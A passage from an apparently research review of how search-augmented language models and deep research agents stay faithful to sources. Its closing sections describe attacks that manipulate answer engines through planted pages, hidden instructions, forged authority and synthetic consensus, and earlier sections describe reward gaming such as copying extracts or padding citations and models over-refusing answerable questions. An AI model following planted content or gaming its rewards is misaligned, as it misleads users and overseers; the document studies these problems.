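| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude. At every level, at least 92% of the links worked and at least 92% of the cited pages were on topic, so a user who only glanced at the sources would have noticed nothing wrong. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, but their method may have caused part of it.

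The judge of support may have seen only part of each page. The paper says the judge of relevance received only the first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, but states no limit for the judge of support. If the same limit applied to both, a claim taken from further down a long page would have counted as unsupported. The opening of a page usually reveals its topic but may not contain the particular figure in the claim, so a limit would produce this combination of high relevance and low support. It would explain the decline only if deeper searches led the models to cite longer pages, or details from further down them.

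The judge also checked each citation separately, which penalizes sentences that combine several pages. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) warns that this kind of scoring can systematically understate accuracy. The software also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. A model given more material may well write more sentences that combine sources and put more sentences before each citation, either of which would lower its score even if it misread nothing.

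The starting points may also be unreliable, because a report based on two tool calls contains few citations. For example, 11 supported citations out of 14 would give the 78.6% figure, and with a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 92%. In the paper's main comparison, frontier models made 73 to 211 tool calls, and GPT-5.4 had 47.7% of its citations supported. That is higher than any of its depth-test results at 10 or more calls, so something other than the number of calls must have affected the scores.

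Support probably declines with depth, since it fell for both models and fell fairly steadily for Claude. The size of the effect is much less certain. Judging whole pages and giving credit for citations that jointly support a claim would resolve much of this uncertainty.

Limiting searches would also make it harder for systems to find answers. *Argus* (2026) describes a research system whose accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, rose as its search budget grew about a hundredfold. BrowseComp scores the final answer, so a system can improve on it while its citations get worse.

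*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that deep research agents fabricated 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. The 10.7% figure mostly reflects Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent, which cited about 113 addresses per question and fabricated 13.3% of them. OpenAI's agent fabricated 3.5%.

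### Errors passed between agents

In many deep research systems, a searcher condenses the pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and a lead agent, or orchestrator, writes the report from those notes. Checking the finished report can reveal an unsupported sentence but not which agent introduced the error. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* therefore compares each agent's output with the inputs that agent received.

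For each sentence, a judge model first looks for supporting passages in the agent's inputs. If they don't fully support the sentence, the error is a hallucination. Otherwise, the judge checks whether the passages that had citations are enough to support it. It then repeats the check with only the passages whose citations the agent carried over. This gives four types of error, shown here with examples from a system called AI-Q.

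| Error | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The inputs don't fully support the sentence | A researcher invented commands for scheduling cloud servers |
| Uncited input reliance | The sentence depends on a passage that had no citation | The lead agent used an uncited note about how trading models work |
| Uncited output | The passage had a citation but the sentence has none | The lead agent paraphrased a note on a 1992 shareholder letter and dropped the link |
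| Insufficient citations | The sentence has only some of the citations it needs | A researcher cited a press release for a $1 billion investment, but took a percentage in the same sentence from other pages |

The paper applies this test to AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open systems on a deep research leaderboard. Agents that handled one document at a time made the fewest errors. Errors appeared in 0.9% of the sentences in MS-Agent's single-page summaries and in 3.8% of AI-Q's extracts from single pages. But the rate was 62.0% when AI-Q's search tool summarized several pages together, and 70.8% in its researcher's notes. Combining sources is probably harder than condensing one, but the model matters too. AI-Q's researcher ran on a much smaller model than its lead agent, and TrajectoryKit, which used a small model throughout, had errors in 14.9% of its single-page summaries.

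Of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% were traced to the lead agent, yet only 30.9% of the lead agent's own sentences had errors, less than half the researcher's rate. The lead agent's share is larger partly because many of the researcher's mistakes never reach the report, and partly because of how errors are traced. The method works backwards from the report and stops at the first agent that fails its own test, so if a researcher invents a claim and the lead agent then drops its citation, the error is attributed to the lead agent. Perfecting the lead agent would therefore remove fewer than 84.7% of the unsupported sentences. About 70% of the lead agent's errors were missing or incomplete citations, and the rest were hallucinations.

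Some errors pass through every later agent unchanged. AI-Q's search tool wrote that a new US Space Force office would share its tracking data with civilian users, a claim that appeared in none of the retrieved pages. The researcher repeated the claim in a note with links to those pages, and the lead agent summarized the note accurately. Both agents followed their inputs, but the report ended up citing genuine articles for an invented claim. In another case, the researcher invented server commands for scheduling, and the lead agent reduced them to a vague statement that such scheduling was possible, which made the invention harder to spot.

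On 50 sentences from AI-Q, the judge model chose the same label as human annotators only 76% of the time (kappa 0.62).

The results suggested two simple changes to AI-Q. One replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the pages the notes cited, so that the lead agent worked from AI-Q's most reliable material. The other added a sentence to the lead agent's instructions telling it not to use information without a citation.

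| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Instruction about citations | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Each change raised citation recall by about five points without noticeably affecting quality. With only 50 questions, the standard errors on recall were 3 to 4 points, so the gains could be partly chance. The gain in precision from using extracts is more convincing. Missing citations also made up a much smaller share of the errors after the change to the instructions, as expected. Neither change appears to make the system more expensive to run, so both seem worth trying in other systems.

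### Loss of hedging

An answer can repeat a page's claim but change how certain it sounds. For example, changing "the drug may help" to "the drug helps" could matter a great deal to a patient.

In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" in answers to 11,000 real Google queries. These words made up 2.5% of the text when GPT-4o mini answered from memory and 1.5% when it used web search, a drop of 40%. The paper's headline figure, a 60% drop, compares answers from memory with AI Overviews, where tentative words made up 1.0% of the text. The 40% figure is the better estimate of search's effect, because AI Overviews run on a different company's model, use a shorter format and appeared for only 57.8% of the queries.

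Words such as "always" and "never" fell from 1.0% of the text to 0.7% with search and 0.5% in AI Overviews. Tentative words declined faster, so the balance shifted towards certainty. The paper therefore overstates its finding when it says that search preserves the language of confidence.

Some loss of hedging is also reasonable. A model that has read a date on a reliable page has less reason to write "probably" than one answering from memory. Huang and colleagues conclude that the answers are more assertive than their sources warrant, but they didn't compare the hedging in each answer with that in its sources. That comparison would show whether the model had dropped a hedge that was in the source or left out one that the source made unnecessary.

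The balance could also shift without any rewriting if the model drew more on pages that were already confident. Huang and colleagues estimated how much of each answer came from each cited page, and found that pages with more words such as "always" and "definitely" contributed more than their share. They measured this with an entailment model and didn't check its results by hand, so unhedged statements may just have been easier to match to the answers. If the effect is real, a cautiously worded page influences the answer less than a confident one, even when the answer cites both.

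## Methods that keep answers to their sources

The simplest way to keep a model faithful to its sources is to tell it to use only the supplied document. This worked every time in Jeripity Venkata's test, though each document was a single sentence. For long answers based on many pages, developers have tried changing how they train the model, how it chooses each word, how it attaches citations, how the draft is processed, and when it declines to answer.

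### Rewards for supported claims

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) learned partly from human feedback to support their answers with evidence. People compared answers, and training made the model more likely to write the kind they preferred. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so newer systems mostly use a language model as the judge. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

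Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an open deep research model with 8 billion parameters this way. To compute their citation reward, they split the answer into claims. For each claim $c$, the judge sets $r(c)$ to 1 if the cited extracts fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. It sets $p(c)$ to 1 if the extracts are relevant and 0 if not. A claim with no citation gets $p(c) = 1$, and its $r(c)$ is 1 if it needs no source and 0 if it does. The reward is

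$$0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

where $\overline{F_1}$ is the harmonic mean of $r(c)$ and $p(c)$, averaged over all claims, and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is the share of cited labels that match an extract the model actually retrieved.

The earlier answer about a lawn full of weeds would get a fairly high reward of $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76$, because three of its five statements score 1, two score 0, and all its links are real. The link to a page on lawnmowers doesn't lower the reward, because the judge reads all of a statement's extracts together. Deleting the two unsupported statements would raise the reward to 1, which is what a developer would want. Unfortunately, deleting everything except the sentence about long grass would do the same. An answer that cited a real but irrelevant extract for every claim would still get a reward of 0.4.

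Copying also scores well, because an extract necessarily supports a sentence lifted from it. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the same 0.6 and 0.4 weights, and its instructions to the judge may encourage copying, since they describe a fully supported statement and its extract as "almost identical". Simpler rewards are even easier to exploit. *CTRL-RAG* (2026) describes one that measures how many of the required documents the answer cites. A model trained on that reward alone could maximize it by citing every document.

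Shao and colleagues add a separate reward for content, which makes these tricks less effective. For most training questions, a language model reads search results and lists points that a good answer should contain. A one-sentence answer scores low because it misses most of these points. During training, the language model also compares the answers and writes new criteria, including penalties for faults such as copying extracts word for word. The system keeps the new criteria on which the current answers differ most, because the model being trained learns nothing from a criterion that every answer meets.

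The original model with search scored 57.2 on a benchmark of scientific questions that includes citation recall and precision in its score. Training the model to imitate about 16,000 examples from GPT-5 raised its score to 72.3 and took 136 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 88.3, compared with 79.6 for OpenAI's deep research system. However, this stage took 27,000 GPU-hours, or about ten weeks on 16 GPUs.

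The citation reward may have contributed little to this gain. Shao and colleagues split a training run in two, used the citation reward in only one branch, and found that both branches performed about equally well. They attribute the gain to the content criteria. However, the model may have learned to cite before the split, and the main run used the citation reward only for its first 650 steps.

If a model is rewarded only for its finished answer, a lucky search gets the same reward as a careful one. *MCite-RL* (2026), which trains models to cite parts of images, therefore rewards both the final citation and intermediate steps that cover the right region.

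### Context-aware decoding

Decoding methods leave the model unchanged and alter how it picks each word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model with and without the page and favours words that the page made more likely:

$$\tilde{p}(y) \propto p(y \mid \text{page, question}) \left[\frac{p(y \mid \text{page, question})}{p(y \mid \text{question})}\right]^a$$

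Setting $a = 0$ gives ordinary decoding, and larger values give the page more weight. Here is the calculation with $a = 1$ for a question where the page and the model's memory give different answers.

| | With the page | Without it | Score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page's answer | 0.45 | 0.10 | $0.45 \times 0.45/0.10 = 2.025$ | 0.86 |
| Remembered answer | 0.55 | 0.90 | $0.55 \times 0.55/0.90 = 0.336$ | 0.14 |

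Under ordinary decoding, the answer the model remembers is slightly more likely than the page's answer. With this calculation, the page's answer becomes much more likely. This corrects the answer when the page is up to date and the model's memory isn't. But if the page is false, it cuts the probability of the true answer from 0.55 to 0.14.

The method helped 2023 models a great deal. On Longpre and colleagues' questions with swapped names, LLaMA-30B gave the document's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with $a = 1$. An automatic score for the factual consistency of the model's news summaries rose from 76.8 to 87.8.

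Newer models already follow pages closely, so they have less to gain. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) first checked which answers each model knew, then gave it either a correct or a false page. The table shows how often two of the models they tested gave exactly the right answer. "Adaptive" is their own method.

| Model and decoding method | Memory wrong, page right | Memory right, page wrong | Both right |
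|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 59.5% | 4.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, context-aware | 21.8% | 0.8% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, adaptive | 75.0% | 33.3% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 89.5% | 1.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, context-aware | 25.8% | 0.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, adaptive | 85.8% | 15.8% | 88.3% |

Context-aware decoding did badly even when the page was right, partly because the test required an exact match. When asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama copied a whole sentence about Sudan instead of answering "Sudan", so its answer was factually correct but in the wrong format. Qwen shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander".

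The ratio in the formula can also make nonsense more likely. If a stray word had a probability of 0.1% with the page and 0.001% without it, the formula would multiply its weight by 100, giving it a final probability of about 4% in the worked example. With strong settings, a third model, Mistral 7B, printed rows of underscores and scraps of website boilerplate.

Some later methods vary the strength of the adjustment. *AdaCAD* (2024) sets it for each word according to how much the two sets of probabilities differ. *CoCoA* (2025) also adapts the strength, on the grounds that a fixed one over-corrects when the page and the model's memory agree. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) predicts conflicts from the model's attention, which shows which parts of the text it is using. All of these methods assume that the page should override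 the model's memory. When the page was false, none of the older methods that Jiang and colleagues tested gave the right answer more than 3.5% of the time.

The adaptive method compares the probability of the model's top answer with and without the page. If the probability is higher with the page, the method boosts the page's influence. Otherwise, it shifts back towards the model's memory. In the worked example, the top probabilities are 0.55 with the page and 0.90 without it, so the method favours memory and the probability of the page's answer falls from 0.45 to about 0.39. This helps only if the page is false. The method relies on the model's confidence and uses no evidence about whether the page is true, so it still gave the wrong answer to at least two thirds of the questions with false pages. It also lowered Qwen's score on a standard set of Google questions with good pages from 60.4%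 to 48.4%.

All these methods run the model twice for each word. They also need access to its probabilities, so outside developers can't use them on a service that returns only text. A company could apply them to its own model, but most commercial models already follow a page that plainly answers the question.

A model can also report both the value on the page and the value in its memory. Abbas and colleagues found that in about a quarter of their records for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the answer included the altered value from the page, the remembered value, and a warning that the source seemed wrong. The smaller models they tested almost never did this. Such an answer is more useful to a reader than either value alone, because it shows that the value needs checking.

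### Producing citations

#### During or after writing

A model can write its citations along with the text, or a separate step can add them to a finished draft. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches, mostly with the same 8-billion-parameter model. "Coverage" is the share of the reference citations that the answer includes, and "correctness" is citation F1 against the same reference citations.

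| Test | With the text: coverage | With the text: correctness | Afterwards: coverage | Afterwards: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 37% | 21% | 75% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 12% | 78% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 27% | 99% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 27% | 94% | 74% | 75% |

Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the text is written for most high-stakes uses, and generating them with the text when precision matters most. The second recommendation depends largely on the FEVER result, which is hard to interpret. They define coverage in almost the same words as recall, but if recall were 27%, correctness could not exceed 43%, so coverage must measure something else in practice.

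The comparison also doesn't isolate timing. On ALCE, the method that cited after writing searched for evidence repeatedly, while the one that cited during writing reasoned step by step about its citations. For citations written with the text, adding retrieval raised correctness on FEVER from 27% to 77%, a larger difference than timing made in any of the tests. So improving the search probably matters more than choosing when to cite.

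Each approach has a weakness that these scores don't measure. Adding citations afterwards makes post-rationalization easy, since the search for support can turn up a page the model never used. Prompts for citing during writing often include worked examples, which may do harm. Abbas and colleagues found that the share of claims drawn from the model's memory rose from 5.4% to 12.6% when the number of examples went from zero to four.

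#### Exact passages

Anthropic offers a third approach in the interface developers use to run its Claude models. Software splits the supplied documents into sentences or other chunks, the model cites those chunks, and the software extracts the quoted text. According to the feature's documentation, *Citations*, this guarantees that every citation points to a real place in the supplied documents. Developers also aren't charged for the quotations as generated text.

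The developer Simon Willison compares this to "deterministic quoting", a design by Matt Yeung in which software copies quotations so the model can't alter them. He notes that building such a system from scratch takes complex code. This approach prevents invented quotations, but the model can still attach a real passage to a claim that the passage doesn't support.

#### Finding the sentences that mattered

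Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, look for the sentences that caused a statement. They remove a random selection of sentences from the context, measure the probability that the model would write the same statement, and repeat this with other selections. They then fit the equation

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

where $f(v)$ is the probability of the statement, $b$ is a constant, and $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ was present and 0 if it wasn't. The weight $w_i$ estimates how much that sentence contributed. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero. In one example, 32 runs of the model were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

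Unlike removing one sentence at a time, removing random groups of sentences can detect two sentences that state the same fact, because some groups include both. It can also find a sentence that the model misread, which a search for supporting sentences would not return.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use a similar test to improve the citations a model writes. For a statement $r$, a context $C$ and the cited sentences $E$, they add the drop in log-probability when the cited sentences are removed to the change when only those sentences remain. The term for the full context cancels, which leaves

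$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

Suppose the model would write a statement with probability 0.35 when given only the cited sentences and 0.05 when given everything except them. The reward is $\log(0.35/0.05)$, or about 1.9. If the model has memorized that Berlin is the capital of Germany, both probabilities will be near 1 and the reward will be near zero, whichever sentences it cites. The method therefore gives little guidance on the claims where the model is most likely to cite sentences it did not use.

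Chuang and colleagues started with a model already trained to cite. They generated ten sets of citations for each statement and kept the set with the highest reward, which raised average citation F1 on LongBench-Cite from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model to prefer such citations gave 77.9 without the extra generation, and combining the two methods gave 79.1. Training barely changed the accuracy of the answers. Anthropic's citation feature scored 81.3 with a much larger model.

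A model can game this reward too, by citing more sentences so that the important one is more likely to be among them. On one question set, a model trained without a correction for length cited nearly twice as much text as before, and its precision fell from 77.9% to 62.9%. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby citations to the worse example in each training pair, so that length no longer indicated which was better. Precision then rose to 82.3%. Even with this correction, using 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000 made the citations longer and less accurate.

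ContextCite scored 68.9 on LongBench-Cite with 256 runs of the model and 64.3 with 32. The benchmark is somewhat unfair to ContextCite because it rewards citing sentences that support the answer, so correctly identifying a sentence that the model misread would count as a mistake.

### Checking and revising a draft

A system can also check each claim after drafting and revise it, delete it or change its citation. RARR, an early example from 2022 by Luyu Gao and colleagues, searched for evidence on the claims in a draft and edited any that conflicted with what it found. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested three versions of this method on 63 research briefs. In the table, faithfulness is a score from 0 to 1, and the next column shows the share of a set of reference papers that each brief cited.

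| Version | Faithfulness | Reference papers cited | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.437 | 38.5% | 0.168 |
| Gate | 0.689 | 26.7% | 0.184 |
| Revise | 0.659 | 29.9% | 0.197 |
| Reattribute | 0.672 | 27.5% | 0.185 |

All three versions dropped weak claims or gave them new citations. Faithfulness rose by about half, but the briefs cited 22–31% fewer of the papers they should have cited. The last column matches the paper's combined score. The paper concludes that no version beat the first draft on that score, presumably because such small gains on 63 tasks could be chance. A user who values reliability more than breadth might still prefer the checked versions.

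Checking can't make up for a poor search. In a related experiment with longer briefs, the search found only 43% of the reference papers, and the model cited more than 90% of those it received. Finding the right papers doesn't ensure faithful writing either. In a comparison version labeled "Oracle", every cited paper was a reference paper, but faithfulness was only 0.289.

The amount of supported text lost to a check depends on the verifier. Suppose a draft has 100 claims, 80 of them supported, and HallOumi makes errors at the rates measured in the health audit. Deleting every claim it rejects would remove 18 of the 20 unsupported claims but also 19 of the supported ones. About 97% of the remaining claims would be supported, but the draft would be more than a third shorter. It therefore seems better to recheck the page when the verifier rejects a claim than to delete the claim automatically.

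*FineRef* (2026) trains a model to check its own citations. The model drafts an answer, classifies the errors in its citations and writes a correction. Training rewards the model for classifying errors correctly, for good citations and answers in both the draft and the correction, and for improving on the draft. On its own, the reward for improvement would encourage the model to write a bad draft and then fix it, but rewarding the draft's quality as well reduces this incentive.

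### Deciding when to abstain

When the evidence is too weak, it may be best not to answer. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) has the model list the information a question requires, judge how well supported each item is, and answer only if its confidence is high enough. The paper measures such systems by coverage, here the share of questions answered, and by accuracy on those questions. Both measures are needed, since a system could get perfect accuracy by answering only one easy question.

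*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) shows the trade-off on a question set with deliberately biased evidence. Its system scores the risk of each answer and withholds the riskiest. The paper's accuracy figures imply these totals per 100 questions.

| Declined | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.6 | 47.4 | 52.6% |
| 20 | 49.6 | 30.4 | 62.0% |
| 50 | 39.0 | 11.0 | 78.0% |

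Declining the first 20 questions avoids 17 wrong answers and loses 3 right ones. Declining another 30 avoids about 19 wrong answers but loses about 11 right ones. Declining those 30 is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.55 times the benefit of a right one. That is surely true for drug doses but may not be for film trivia. A standard relevance score worked much worse on the same questions because it was often high for answers based on biased pages.

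Training a model to abstain doesn't always beat a simple cutoff on an uncertainty score. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared the two approaches on three sets of factual questions, setting the cutoff to answer as many questions as each trained model did. R-Tuning, which trains models to decline questions they can't answer, was wrong on 29.0% of the questions it answered, compared with 23.6% for the cutoff. TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method, did better than the cutoff, with an error rate of 28.1% compared with 31.4%.

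An answer engine should decide whether to answer or abstain based on the pages as well as the model's confidence. *Twin Worlds* (2026) criticizes most existing methods for ignoring how outside evidence affects the answer. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) trains a model to answer when correct evidence is present, even alongside a conflicting page, and to abstain when that evidence is missing. The training pairs the same question with several contexts, so the model can't learn simply to refuse certain topics.

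Such training can make a model too cautious, because refusing is easier than finding an answer in messy evidence. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) counters this by adding irrelevant passages to contexts that contain enough evidence, so the model learns to answer despite them. In tests by *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 correctly abstained on every task with contradictory evidence, while many models relied on one source. The paper also reports that Claude was the most likely to refuse questions it could have answered.

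Search results can also make a model less likely to abstain if they contain plausible answers but no page saying that the question has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) labels documents that give a reason to abstain, such as a flaw in the question. It also adds artificial documents of this kind to the collection, including some that say historical records are missing.

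An engine can leave out the claims it can't support instead of refusing the whole question. Onweller and colleagues suggest that this restraint explains some of the differences between companies. GPT-5 Mini attached the most citations to its reports, and their judge found support for only 38.9% of them. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 76.8%. But the pattern is inconsistent, since two other Claude models scored 52–54%, below GPT-5.2 at 58.8%. Asking one model for fewer citations on the same questions would be a better test.

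Abstention protects least against a page that gives a clear but false answer. Such a page counts as sufficient context under Joren and colleagues' definition, so an engine that relied on their test alone would answer from it.

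## Pages written to change the answer

When a model follows its pages closely, publishers have a reason to write for it. They can try to change an answer by making a true page more visible, planting a false claim, or faking agreement among sources. Suppose a company sells a weedkiller for lawns. If it rewrites a page of accurate instructions more clearly, users may be better off. If it publishes an invented test that its product won, that is a planted page, meaning a page published to change the answers that answer engines give. If it then repeats the invented result in a review, a news story and a forum post under different names, it creates a synthetic consensus, which is a set of planted pages that look independent and agree with one another. A company can also fake agreement about a true claim, which leaves the answer correct but makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is.

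### Making a page more visible

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing or rewriting pages so that answer engines cite and follow them more often. In 2024, Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues measured a page's visibility by how much of an answer cites it and how early the citing sentences appear. They had a language model rewrite pages using hand-picked strategies, such as adding quotations or making the text more fluent.

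*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for strategies. For each of thousands of questions, the AutoGEO system finds the two pages that differ most in visibility. A language model explains the difference, merges the explanations into rules and rewrites other pages to fit them. Many of the rules are what a good editor would suggest, such as covering the whole topic. The table shows the results for research questions, with a Gemini model writing the answers.

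| Version of the page | Visibility |
|---|---|
| Original | 20.2% |
| Stuffed with keywords | 22.7% |
| Quotations added | 24.8% |
| More fluent wording | 27.8% |
| AutoGEO with a small model | 38.5% |
| AutoGEO with a large model | 43.8% |

Each question came with five pages, so an average page starts with about a fifth of the answer. If one page rises to 43.8%, the other four are left with an average of about 14%. A publisher who rewrites a page therefore mostly takes share from other publishers, and if all five used the tool, the average gain would be zero. The small model costs less than 1% as much to run as the large one, so a publisher could cheaply rewrite a whole website.

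Wu and colleagues call their method cooperative because it aims to preserve the quality of the answers. They train the small model with rewards for both visibility and keeping the original page's key points. With Gemini, the answers stayed about as clear, insightful and well cited as before. But with Claude 3 Haiku, citation precision on the research questions fell from 96.5% to 85.0%.

They also tested two manipulative methods, which raised visibility to only about 31%. Most quality scores fell by only about one or two points and a few didn't fall at all, despite their claim that such methods always degrade answers. Ordinary rewriting gained more visibility than manipulation did, which is the more useful result for publishers.

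Keeping a page's key points protects users only if those points are true. A cooperative rewrite of the satirical article about eating rocks would keep the advice and make it more visible.

Automated rewriting can also add false claims. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which software added text to the description of the last product in a list of ten from Amazon's search. Some of the added text resembled a review by a buyer who did not exist. Without the added text, the four models tested never ranked the product in their top five. With it, the product came first in 80.3% of trials under the best method. This is probably close to a best case for the seller, because the software could test its text against the same ten products that the model would rank, while a seller in a live search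 can't be sure which competitors will appear.

### What early attacks assumed

PoisonedRAG, an attack by Wei Zou and colleagues, showed that a few false passages can make a RAG system give an answer the attacker chose, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. As Mochizuki and Noguchi point out, the attack targets questions with a single short answer. It also assumes that the attacker can add text to the system's database, whereas on the open web the harder part is getting the page retrieved.

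How hard it is to change an answer by publishing a page depends partly on which publishers the engine prefers. Mochizuki and Noguchi collected 3,861 answers about political parties in the United States and Japan, and rated the cited sources by how difficult it would be for an outsider to publish on them. Answers about ruling parties relied more on sources where outsiders can publish easily. The study didn't attempt to manipulate any answers.

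In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) attacked two commercial answer engines, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They put pages for invented products on a website they controlled and asked the engines to recommend something from that site. This guaranteed that the engines would find the pages, so the experiment didn't test whether the pages could rank high enough to be found in an ordinary search. Most of the manipulated pages contained instructions to the model, but exaggerated claims were sometimes enough in their tests of plugins.

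Manipulating an invented camera's page made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend it as a comparable one. Bing had recommended both cameras every time before the attack, so the manipulation worked by making it recommend the competitor less often. When an invented camera competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon, manipulation raised its recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

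Nestaas and colleagues describe the resulting competition as a prisoner's dilemma. A seller did better by manipulating its page, however many competitors had already done so. But when all of them did it, the engines recommended every product less often, and Claude 3 Opus, running on Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything. The researchers reported their findings to the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft said it was adding protections.

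### SearchGEO

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models on the same manipulated search results. Its test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, the researchers saved real Google results and replaced either the first result or the first three with fabricated ones promoting a brand that doesn't exist. The model could search again, and sufficiently different queries returned only real results. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended the invented brand. No model recommended it in the 572 runs without manipulation.

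| What the attacker changed | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions on a page | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false statements on a page | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| The snippet in the search results, but not the page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page with forged authority, such as a fake institute | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently (synthetic consensus) | 24.8% | 72.7% |
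| A forged authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

The most effective attacks supplied false evidence rather than instructions, and the models drew the conclusion themselves. The difference was clearest in Gemini 3 Flash, which followed hidden instructions in 2.3% of cases but accepted false statements hidden in the same way in 18.2%.

| Model | All attacks | Forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Authority with citation chain |
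|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
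| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Chen and colleagues worry that cheaper models leave their users less protected. Cheaper models did do worse within each company's range, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than several small models from other companies, so price is a poor guide to protection when comparing models from different companies.

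The citation chain's success rate also varied with the subject of the question. Averaged over the models, it was 65.7% for consumer technology, 42.0% for law, 23.1% for health and 18.2% for finance. This may be because an unknown password manager is more plausible than an unknown diabetes treatment.

Some attacks changed the answer without getting the brand recommended. A judge model scored how far each answer had moved towards the attacker's goal, from 0 to 1. Of the failed citation chains, 15.0% moved the answer by at least 0.3, compared with 2.5% of the failed hidden instructions. Hidden instructions almost never worked, so 2.5% may be roughly what random variation produces.

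Models also overrated the credibility of their own manipulated answers. On consumer technology, an outside judge gave the successfully manipulated answers an average credibility score of 0.30, while the models that had written them gave 0.61. A model reviewing its own draft would therefore miss much of the damage.

#### Distinct sources and repetition

Chen and colleagues varied the number of fabricated results in tests of Gemini 3 Flash. Synthetic consensus succeeded in 39% of cases with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same authoritative page two or three times made almost no difference. The position of the results also had no clear effect, and three pages that agreed succeeded about as often at the bottom of the list as at the top.

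A model has good reason to take agreement seriously. If reviewers judge a product independently, each recommendation multiplies the odds that it is good:

$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{reviews})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{reviews})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(\text{review}_i \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{review}_i \mid \text{bad})}$$

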